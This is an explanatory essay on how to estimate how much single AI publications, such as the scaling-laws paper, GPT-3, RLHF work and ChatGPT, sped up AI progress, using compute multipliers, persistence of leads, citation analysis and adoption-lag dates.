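# How to estimate how much a single publication sped up AI progress

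## What does it mean to say that a paper sped up AI?

AI researchers publish most of their work in papers that anyone can download, and competing companies copy the methods and build on the results. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI therefore think publishing certain papers was a mistake, because it gave everyone useful knowledge at once and left the world less time to prepare. Others reply that someone else would soon have found the same thing. Both sides usually measure the speedup in time, with estimates from a few days to a year or more.

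### The publications in dispute

Four cases come up again and again, and the company OpenAI had a part in all of them.

The earliest of these results on language models concerns size. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers measure its prediction error as a number called the loss, which they can lower by using more adjustable numbers inside the model (parameters), more text or more computation. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power law in each of these three quantities. They had trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. For model size N the law is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant fitted to the data, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent for computation is 0.050,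 so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. These gains are modest, but a laboratory could now predict roughly what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra computation between model size and data. Under their rule, a laboratory with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and the data set less than twice as large. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), Hestness and colleagues had suggested as early as 2017 that performance scales predictably, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule in 2022.

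GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that it could take on a new task from examples typed into its input (usually 10 to 100), with no further training. It answered 71.2% of the questions on one trivia test, beating even systems trained for such tests when neither could look anything up. The method was close to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues call the change "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. OpenAI kept the trained model to itself and let outsiders use it through an API, an interface for software developers.

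Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip. If R1 and R2 are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). The system then practised to earn high scores from this network. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the basic approach already existed, and claimed as their contribution making it work on much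 harder tasks.

OpenAI's researchers spent the following years applying the technique to language. Paul Christiano, who led that work for part of the time, recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the first project on language models finished in 2019, much later than he had planned. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the technique to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained the model on examples of good answers written by 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a predictor on these rankings, and trained the model to produce answers that the predictor scored highly. Judges preferred the resulting InstructGPT, even with only 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3. So "RLHF" in these arguments can mean one paper or five years of work.

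ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI launched in November 2022 with a web post. In the post, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had used the methods of InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, on a base model that had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT was free to use, and AIwire reported over a million users less than a week after launch (*OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg*, 2022). A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quoted a Reuters report in which analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

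### Two histories

Take history as it happened, and imagine a second history that matches it in every detail until the day of publication. On that day something drops out of the second history, and from then on the two may drift apart. Now pick a milestone and find its date in each. The counterfactual speed-up is the difference:

speed-up = (date of the milestone without the publication) − (date of the milestone with it)

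If a laboratory passed a milestone in December 2020 and would have passed it in April 2021 without the publication, the speed-up is four months. It is zero if someone else would have supplied the same result in time, and negative if the publication delayed the milestone by leading researchers to an unproductive approach. Only the actual date is on record, so any claimed speed-up relies on a guess about the other date, which is best given as a range.

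Speedups are measured in calendar time, but a figure of three months at a single milestone doesn't show whether a paper moved the field ahead once or raised its pace. If it moved the field ahead once, research then continues at its old pace and the lead stays at three months. If it raised the pace, the gap between the histories with and without the paper keeps widening. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction between "advancements" and "speed-ups" in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023), where he compares original and altered courses for the whole future of humanity.

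People often give the observed delay between a publication and the work that followed it, instead of estimating how much the publication sped that work up. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) track how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to the next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of about equal quality, after 23 months. On an online forum, a reader told Cottier they were much less interested in these delays than in how much sooner those projects happened because of GPT-3's release. Cottier replied that this was much harder to estimate. His best guess for DeepMind and Google was six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

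The seven months are an adoption lag, the time between a publication and another group's use of its result. Anyone can compute a lag from the dates of what actually happened, but it puts almost no limit on the speed-up. If DeepMind had planned Gopher all along and GPT-3 changed nothing, the speed-up was zero. If DeepMind started work because of the paper and would otherwise have started two years later, the speed-up was two years. The lag is seven months in both cases. A long lag is no better as a guide. Meta took 23 months to copy GPT-3, but without GPT-3 it would have had nothing to copy, though it might well have built some other large model.

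Some evidence suggests that, for DeepMind, the truth lies between the extremes. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had begun to scale up language models for their own purposes soon after he arrived. This was months before GPT-3 appeared, so some of the work that led to Gopher did not depend on the paper.

### What a claim has to specify

"GPT-3 sped up AI" has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies what is removed from the alternative history used for comparison, which milestone is being timed, and who has to reach it.

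The estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up AI depends on whether one imagines removing the paper, the API, the public excitement or the model. If only the paper is removed, OpenAI still has the model and still offers it through the API. Much of the excitement might also survive, because Cottier observes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that it surged after the paper, when people began to show on Twitter what they had done with the API. Staff at rival laboratories would also still hear about the model from each other. Cottier's estimate of six months refers to the effect of knowing that GPT-3 existed, and he admits that he could not tell whether insider knowledge, the paper, the hype or some mixture was responsible. Quoting his figure as the effect of the *paper* claims more than he did.

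What the laboratory does in the second history also matters. It might publish a year later, keep the result secret for good, or never do the research. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back for about four months, so discovery and publication were separate events even in the real world.

For RLHF, the counterfactual can remove even more. If only the 2017 paper were missing, the same researchers could still have tried the method on language models. If all of Christiano's work were missing, others might have taken up the idea. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would obviously have done this "or something else equally good". A critic who imagines a world with no RLHF and a defender who imagines a world without one team's RLHF papers can both be right about those worlds and still reach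 different estimates of the speedup.

Milestones range from near and easy to check to distant and vague. It is possible to date a rival's first model as good as GPT-3, or the first chatbot with a mass audience. General AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, has no agreed test, so nobody will be able to date it to within a week. A publication can greatly speed up a rival's model yet hardly affect when general AI arrives, because that also depends on chips, money and many later ideas. Christiano distinguishes two milestones in a footnote. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and he weighs the downside of a "ChatGPT-style wakeup", when the world notices what the systems can do, coming a week earlier.

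He also thinks an early effect can partly undo itself. If developers avoid a technique that makes AI more useful, people underestimate AI for longer and spend less on it, then spend faster once they see their mistake. He calls the gap that builds up in the meantime an overhang. On this argument, a delay at the first milestone shrinks by the time of a later one. How much it shrinks depends on how quickly money and talent can close the gap, which varies by case.

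How much time a paper saves can depend on who reads it. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful. University groups and small companies could read the same paper but not afford the computers. He was 85% confident that none of them had publicly built such a model on its own in the two years after publication. So the paper might have saved one rival many months and a university group none.

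Speeding up a rival is also different from speeding up the frontier, the most advanced work anywhere. OpenAI already had GPT-3, so if Gopher arrived six months early, the world's first model of that quality came no sooner. The frontier speeds up only if the rival goes on to overtake the leader, if it publishes something the leader can use, or if the leader hurries because it feels pursued. Cottier gives weight to the second possibility, that the leading developer can reach advanced AI sooner by using knowledge that others share. People who make claims about "the field" usually average over all these groups and seldom say how they weight them.

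### How a publication has its effect

The most obvious way a paper speeds up AI is by teaching other developers how to do something. Readers of Kaplan and colleagues learn how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. Readers of Ouyang and colleagues learn the steps of RLHF for a language model and roughly how many prompts each step took (13,000 for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final stage). A rival can then skip the experiments it would have needed to find this out. How many it can skip depends on how complete the instructions are. OpenAI did not describe the software it used to train GPT-3, and Cottier thinks other engineers had to spend time filling that gap.

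A publication can also prove that something works while explaining very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Information Hazards* (2011) that the mere demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. GPT-3 fits this description better than the first. It used GPT-2's method on a larger scale, and rivals learned that the larger scale worked. This was useful to know because computing for the whole project, including failed attempts, cost about $49 million by Cottier's estimate. Toby Shevlane, whom Cottier quotes, reports that some researchers thought OpenAI should have withheld the paper rather than the model.

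A publication can also speed up AI by attracting money and people. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to an idea adds risk even though the idea is already known; *Types of information hazards* lists it alongside hazards from data and from ideas. ChatGPT is close to a pure example. OpenAI had published the method in March 2022 and added little to it when it released ChatGPT that November, but many more people then saw it work, some of them with capital to invest or careers to choose. Investors and recruits can speed up work unrelated to the original result, so this effect is the hardest to trace back to its source.

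A publication can also change what rivals believe about each other and about their own priorities. A manager who learns nothing new about the technology may still conclude that a competitor is serious. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, though he said the technical work there had already begun. This kind of push is hard to detect from the citations of later papers.

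Most publications work in several of these ways at once. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities, or hype, first among the factors that accelerated the other developers, ahead of free computing from sponsors and open-source training software. But he defines hype as attention combined with the belief that something is promising, so his ranking doesn't separate the effects of the proof, the money and the change of mind.

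## How is an earlier discovery converted into months of progress?

A paper can give rivals a better method or bring more money into the field. Neither gain is measured in time, so converting them to months takes one method for each. Estimators then have to judge how much of the early gain remains by the milestone they care about.

### Better methods

Laboratories improve their models by buying more computation and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Researchers call the product of these two gains effective compute. A laboratory that uses five times the computation with methods three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute. A technique's compute multiplier, m, is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for the same performance, so a technique with a multiplier of 2 doubles effective compute.

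Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t, so a field that lacks the technique makes up for it once g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives

speed-up in years = ln m / ln g

For example, if m = 2 and g = 15, then ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly current growth rates. It estimates that training compute grows about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, and cites a 2024 study that found efficiency grows 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g between 10 and 30. For typical values of m, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and every once in a while 10.

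| Compute multiplier | g = 5 (methods stand still) | g = 10 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 17.2 months | 12.0 | 10.2 | 8.1 |

A technique is worth less time when everything else is moving quickly, because the field makes up the loss sooner.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did a calculation of this kind for the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. The paper estimated the Transformer's multiplier at 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5, and equated this to "nearly two years of algorithmic progress". That figure comes from dividing by the growth of methods alone, so it estimates how long researchers would have needed to find equal savings elsewhere. Purchased computation was also doubling about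 every six months, and if g includes it, the same multiplier comes to about 11 months. This is how much later a laboratory with a growing budget would have reached the same performance, so it is a mistake to quote the two years as a delay to AI.

Adding up the months for several papers also gives too high a total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of improvements to language models one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold. At g = 15, the combined saving equals about 9 months of progress, while adding up the months for each improvement gives nearly 14.

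### How fast do methods improve?

The growth of computation is fairly easy to measure, but how fast methods improve is disputed. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the loss falls with model size, data and calendar date. They treated the effect of the date as progress in methods. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), a 2.8-fold improvement per year.

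Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how good their methods are, so a regression's estimates can mix the effect of better methods with the effect of more data or computation. In controlled experiments with fixed methods, the exponent that links data to loss is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. They divided the time trend by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent that is too small makes the rate too high. Whitfill's "first-pass" estimate is that they overstated progress about ninefold, but he doesn't claim to know even the direction of the error. In his simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, and the regression returned 16.5% if developers with better methods also used more data, and 93% if they used less.

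Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs instead of relying on dates. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from two changes: the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network, and the correction of Kaplan's rule for dividing computation between model size and data. Both changes save more computation in larger models. So if everyone had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and improved nothing afterwards, its measured advantage over the LSTM would still have grown each year, because the models were growing. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, for the same series of modern models, methods improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

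An online essay of February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that learning algorithms have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself, or about 30% a year. It also disputes Amodei's guess that methods improve about 4x a year, arguing that he probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because a larger number is harder to coordinate, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. That looks like a 1.5x gain in methods, but the figure for computation already includes the new chips at full use, so multiplying the two gains inflates g. The writer admits to having no experience of training language models, which makes the tenfold estimate weaker evidence than the experiments it draws on but doesn't affect the point about double counting.

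Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gathered four estimates ranging from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold a year and settled on a weighted average of about 2.5-fold. The lowest estimate is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. The highest comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers another check by looking for actual models that match an earlier model's capability with less computation, but it found too few to show whether the gains depend on scale.

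This dispute affects estimates for a frontier milestone far less than estimates in "years of algorithmic progress". If methods improve nine times more slowly than Ho and colleagues found, they gain about 12% a year, and with compute growing fivefold a year, g is 5.6. A technique that doubles efficiency is then worth just under five months instead of three. Even if methods never improved, it would be worth 5.2 months. In years of algorithmic progress, the same doubling is worth eight months at Ho and colleagues' rate and six years at a rate nine times slower.

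### Methods that pay off only at scale

The multiplier depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs with between about 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017 and, for a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, 352-fold for those of 2023. The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the sizes they trained, and small errors in the fitted slopes would change it a lot. Most later refinements to the Transformer saved the same proportion of computation at every model size, usually less than half.

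Josephson's team tested a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at any size gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5, while published estimates for methods that need scale are 10 to 50 or more. His example of a method that needs scale is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little in 2019, when its inventors tried it on small models, but became important once models were large enough to run short of memory. The team tested only one small model, so the division between the two kinds of method depends partly on Josephson's reading of other papers.

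An estimate of a speed-up therefore has to use the multiplier at the scale of the milestone. A multiplier taken from the original paper's small experiments can be right for a university group that can afford only small models but far too low for a later frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting Kaplan's rule was worth 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets, or about six months at g = 15, if developers had been following the rule, which is unclear for many models. The February 2026 essay suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 partly because the mistake made little difference while training runs were small, and that someone found it soon after it began to matter. If other methods follow this pattern, publishing a method years early speeds up progress by much less than that many years.

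RLHF fits this conversion badly because its multiplier depends on the milestone. Judges preferred a small InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, so RLHF seems to match the effect of making a model more than a hundred times larger if the milestone is answers that people like, but it doesn't replace any increase in size if the milestone is the lowest prediction error. Josephson left RLHF out of his tests, and Gundlach and colleagues note that instruction fine-tuning makes a model more useful without making its basic training more efficient.

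### Extra money

A publication that attracts money to research can speed up progress even if nobody learns a new method from it. If it raises the whole field's research input by a share x for T years, and progress is proportional to input, the gain is x × T years. For illustration, 3% more input for one year gives 0.03 × 365, or about 11 days of progress.

Twice the money seldom buys twice the progress, because teams working in parallel repeat each other's experiments. Tadepalli uses a standard equation from the economics of growth for this:

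rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is research output, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 stands for duplicated effort, and a positive β for ideas getting harder to find. With λ = 0.5, which is a round number and not a measurement, doubling the research output raises the pace by only 41%. The gain from extra input becomes

speed-up in days = 365 × T × ((1 + x)^λ − 1)

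A 3% increase in input for a year gives 365 × 0.015, or about 5 days of extra progress. A 30% increase for a year would give about 110 days without diminishing returns and about 51 with them.

The value of x is the least reliable number in this estimate. It has to be the publication's share of the whole field's input, minus what investors would have spent anyway. No accounts record that share. Some of the money also goes to serving customers or advertising rather than research.

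### Computation against methods at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared what computation and methods each contributed. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training computation as six times its parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. They then fitted this regression:

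ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term represents methods the whole field shares, the developer term represents a company's private methods, and the remainder represents anything specific to one model. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the computation would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

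The period term implies that matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times the computation. That averages a little over threefold a year, but the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The computation behind the best-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Among all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the differences, and 47% is specific to the individual model.

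Gains multiply, so 7.5 and 5,000 should be compared by their logarithms, and on that scale the shared methods contributed about a quarter as much as computation. The 5,000 depends on an outside estimate of how GPT-4.5 was trained, because OpenAI has not published its size. When Mertens and colleagues left out such estimates, the best late model was DeepSeek V3, which used only about 80 times the computation of Llama 2 70B. Computation was still the largest factor, but the shared methods now contributed nearly half as much. The regression also leaves out models that reason at length before they answer, because there was no data on the computation they use while reasoning. Adding the ten reasoning models that were available made frontier progress depend less on scale. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because a company with better methods may choose to train larger models.

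Even with these doubts, the result limits how much any one technique could have sped up progress at the frontier. At g = 15, all the shared methods of that period together account for about nine months of progress, and a single paper supplied only part of them. Techniques matter more behind the frontier. Among the major developers, the computation needed for a score of 15% fell about 50-fold, and methods account for that fall. So a paper on methods could do a lot to speed up the arrival of moderately capable models that need little computation, but much less for the best models.

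This limit does not apply to a paper that persuades companies to buy more computation. The regression measures how much the extra computation achieved, but not why companies bought it. If a paper convinced them, part of that 80–90% should be credited to the paper. Scaling laws could have this effect, since they make the return on a larger model predictable. Suppose a paper raises the growth of computation from 4x to 5x a year for two years. The field then has 1.56 times the computation it would otherwise have had, which is worth about two months of progress at g = 15. A laboratory that trains a model ten times larger than it had planned gains about ten months. The supply of chips and money limits these gains.

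### How much of a lead survives

If someone else would have found the same result 11 months later, the paper brought the first use of that result forward by 11 months. This rediscovery delay needs evidence of its own. For a distant milestone, such as general AI, the formula is

speed-up at the late milestone = rediscovery delay × persistence

where persistence is the share of the early lead that remains. For illustration, an 11-month delay gives about 1 month at 10% persistence and 5.5 months at 50%. The choice of persistence thus changes the answer fivefold, even between people who agree about the delay.

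How long a lead lasts depends mainly on what makes research grow. Suppose research input grows at a rate that doesn't depend on what happens in AI. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. In his equation with λ = 0.5, research that took ten days last year takes about six and a half days this year. A lead consists of research already done, so its length also shrinks by about a third each year. Half of it is left after about 1.6 years and a tenth after a little over five.

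The lead lasts much longer if progress in AI funds the next round of research. A company with a better model earns more, spends the revenue on chips and staff, and so has its next model sooner. Research that builds on the earlier result also starts sooner. In the extreme case, where all growth in research comes from AI's own progress, an 11-month lead stays 11 months, because every later development also happens 11 months sooner. AI systems that do AI research would push the field toward this case. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, such research keeps accelerating without more chips or people, though he warns that this share is not a probability.

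Bottlenecks elsewhere reduce how much of the head start from an earlier discovery persists. If a milestone has to wait for a data centre to open, a laboratory that has the right method by then gains nothing from having had it earlier. Rivals who catch up also shrink the head start, because once they find the same result, the only lasting difference is what others built on it in the meantime. Christiano's overhang argument relies on a similar effect.

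For a technique that only saves computation, the first formula also limits the lead. If the multiplier is 2 and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a world without the technique runs about three months behind, even if 11 months pass before someone rediscovers it. Persistence at a frontier milestone is therefore at most about 28%. Applying 50% persistence to the 11 months would give 5.5 months, which is more than the technique could have saved unless it also brought in money or opened up new research.

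## What do citations and adoption dates show?

The formulas above require knowing who used a published result and what they would have done without it. Most people start with citations because large databases collect papers' reference lists. The dates of later models are a second source of evidence. For a few models, outsiders can also trace which choices the developers took from others.

### What a citation count measures

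A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that cite it. It doesn't measure time, so a paper with ten thousand citations could have brought the field forward by a year or by a day.

The count also treats citations from authors who build on a paper the same as citations from authors who mention it as background or out of courtesy. Jansen (2026), in *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, calls citation counts inexpensive but noisy for this reason. *MIRAI* (2026), a paper on predicting which research will have high impact, lists further problems: people can manipulate counts, fields differ in how much they cite, and recent papers have had little time to collect citations. This last problem matters in AI, where people often argue about a paper within months of its release. *MIRAI* favors PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. PageRank is better at identifying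 milestone papers, but it still ranks papers by importance and doesn't measure timing.

A larger problem is that later authors could have cited something else. If Kaplan and colleagues had never published their scaling laws, some of the people who cite them would have cited the 2017 work of Hestness and colleagues, and others would have waited for a later paper. If two groups find the same result two weeks apart and everyone cites the first, that paper will have a very high citation count, even though the field would have lost only two weeks without it.

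Companies that publish little also use results without citing them. OpenAI announced ChatGPT in a web post, and a company that trains a model privately adds no citations. In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models. University groups still publish what they use, so they make up a growing share of the citation record, but they could not afford to train a model like GPT-3. Citations are therefore most complete for the groups that have the least effect on when frontier milestones are reached.

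### Can statistics recover the missing comparison?

*CausalCite* (2023) defines the effect of a paper a on a follow-up paper b as a difference between two outcomes:

pairwise causal impact = (outcome for b, given a's influence) − (outcome for b without a's influence)

Adding this up over all the follow-up papers gives a's total impact, and dividing that total by the number of follow-up papers gives its average impact. Nobody can observe the outcome without a's influence, so we have to estimate it statistically.

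If the outcome were the date of a follow-up paper b, the definition would give a speed-up for b, but adding up the speed-ups of all follow-up papers would be misleading. Ten follow-up projects that each finish three months sooner add up to 30 months, but if they ran side by side, the field gained only about three. Some follow-up papers also exist only because of a, so there is no date without a to subtract from.

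Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, looked for an effect in the numbers of papers on a topic. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Their event was the year 2012, when a neural network sharply improved image recognition in a public contest. From a database of academic papers they took 318,061 papers that had appeared at AI conferences. Papers that the database's automatic labels linked to neural networks formed the affected group, and all the others formed the comparison group. They compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017, using

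effect = log₂(affected after / affected before) − log₂(comparison after / comparison before)

Suppose neural-network papers in some field rose from 100 to 400 while other papers rose from 1,000 to 2,000. The growth factors are 4 and 2, and their base-2 logarithms are 2 and 1, so the effect is the difference, 1. This means neural-network papers grew by twice the factor expected from the field's general growth.

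Ochiai and Matsuo report that the number of publications changed by 42% in computer vision, 35% in language processing, and between 4% and 6% in the other four fields. If these percentages are logarithms multiplied by 100, the computer vision figure means a rise of about 34%.

The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the 2012 event. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption and check it by looking at the years before the event. When Ochiai and Matsuo compared the trends from 2002 to 2011, computer vision and language processing failed the check. Only "Classical AI", their name for the general AI conferences, passed, and the effect there was 5%.

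The failed test undermines both the 42% and the 35% estimates. Suppose the number of neural-network papers had been growing by 20% a year and the number of other papers by 10%, and the 2012 contest changed nothing. Over the six years between the two periods, the first group would have grown 2.99-fold and the second 1.77-fold. The formula would then give an effect of 75%, all of it from growth that was already under way. If neural-network papers had instead been growing more slowly than the rest, the formula would understate a real effect. The failed test does not show which of these happened, so 42% and 35% cannot be treated as either minimums or maximums.

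The comparison group is also a problem. A vision researcher who switched from older methods to neural networks in 2013 added a paper to one group and removed one from the other, so the formula counts the switch twice. Ochiai and Matsuo warn that papers in one group cite papers in the other, and that other trends in the same years could distort the result. One of their comparisons did pass the trends test. The share of speech-recognition papers that cite work in computer vision rose 17.4 percentage points more among neural-network papers than among others. This suggests that neural networks helped ideas spread between fields, but it doesn't date any advance.

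This design would be hard to adapt to a single AI paper. The event in the study is the rise of a whole topic, which is much larger than one publication. Also, anyone can download a paper on the day it comes out, which leaves few unaffected groups for comparison.

### Twin papers and traced contributions

In *Twin Papers*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022) used a better comparison group, pairs of papers that cite each other. This usually happens when two teams work on similar topics at the same time and notice each other's work before they publish. They found 87,396 such pairs in a database of computer science papers. In 85% of them, both papers appeared in the same year or one year apart. The paired papers had more similar summaries than random pairs did, and their authors tended to have collaborators in common.

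If one twin has a feature that the other lacks, the difference in their citations estimates the effect of that feature. Sato and colleagues tested this with the word "learning" in the title, which they expected to have no effect. Machine-learning papers collect more citations than theoretical ones, so a simple comparison of papers at four conferences suggested that the word raised citations by about 10%. Among twins, the estimated effect almost disappeared.

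They then tried features that might matter:

| Feature of one twin | Pairs | Citations compared with the other twin |
|---|---|---|
| A colon in the title | 21,080 | 1.28 times |
| A longer list of references | 81,857 | 1.64 times |
| At least one citation by its own authors | 10,582 | 2.46 times |
| Publication in a leading signal-processing journal, not the field's main conference | 178 | 6.9 times |
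| Earlier publication | not given | 0.88 times |

Where the authors published thus mattered far more to the citation count than whether they came first. Coming first even seems to have slightly lowered the count, perhaps because the later papers were better, as Sato and colleagues suggest. So raw citation counts are a poor guide in a dispute about timing, even between papers on the same topic.

Comparing twin papers cannot show how much either one sped up progress, because both were published and we cannot observe what would have happened without one of them. Sato and colleagues also note that each twin affects how the other is received. Still, the size of the collection suggests that parallel work is common in computer science, although two papers on the same topic may not contain the same result.

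Jansen's graph is an attempt to distinguish work that a paper builds on from work it only mentions. A language model read the full text of 655,000 open-access papers and listed each paper's contributions, about nine per paper. For each contribution, it then listed the prerequisites the authors had built on and matched each one to a specific contribution in an earlier paper. The resulting network has 6 million contributions and 36 million links between them. To see where BERT, a Google language model, came from, a reader can follow the links back through several generations of earlier ideas.

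The links are fairly accurate. When Jansen checked 149 prerequisites by hand, 7% were wrong. Two other language models judged 250 random links, and one rejected 4% and the other rejected 12%. Error rates were 1% to 8% among links that the original model had marked as high confidence.

The graph would measure influence better than a citation count because it would distinguish papers that build on a publication from those that only mention it. But it covers only open-access papers, so it too misses companies' private work, and it relies on what authors say they built on. A link from a method to its prerequisite shows that a team used the prerequisite, but not how long the team would have needed to find an alternative. An estimator could search the graph for similar contributions available at the time, as candidates for what the team would have used instead. Deciding whether a candidate would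 have worked takes an expert or an experiment.

### Which dates make up an adoption lag?

The dates of actual models avoid the problem of citations by researchers who didn't use the paper, because developers don't spend millions of dollars on a model just to acknowledge earlier work. But Cottier's lags for GPT-3, seven months to DeepMind's Gopher and 23 months to Meta's OPT-175B, depend on which events count as the start and the end.

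Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, but its paper appeared in May 2020. Gopher trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020, and DeepMind did not publish it for another year.

| Measured from | Measured to | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 trained, October 2019 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | 14 months |
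| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | 19 months |

The seven-month gap is the right measure of the paper's influence on DeepMind's work, because DeepMind could respond only after the paper appeared. The 14-month gap measures how far behind DeepMind was in ability. A historian who had only the two papers would find a 19-month gap and might conclude that DeepMind was slow to react.

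The lag between a paper and a rival's project can rule out the paper as the prompt only if it is shorter than the least time such a project takes. Meta's work on OPT-175B lasted 78 days, 33 of them for the training run, so the GPT-3 paper could not have prompted a similar model that a rival finished six weeks later. Gopher's final run began about five months after the paper, which left DeepMind enough time to plan the whole project in response. That lag fits both a quick response to the paper and work already under way, so Cottier had to ask people at DeepMind.

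A long lag is also hard to interpret, because the date of a replica can depend on chip prices and budgets as well as on the original paper. About four months passed between the end of OPT-175B's training and its paper. Counting back through those months and the 78 days, the project started around October 2021, some 17 months after GPT-3. Meta spent most of the 23 months on other things. One reason to wait was price. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's $1.7 million, partly because Meta had a newer chip that was up to six times as efficient. A company that wants a model for research and is in no hurry can save money by waiting.

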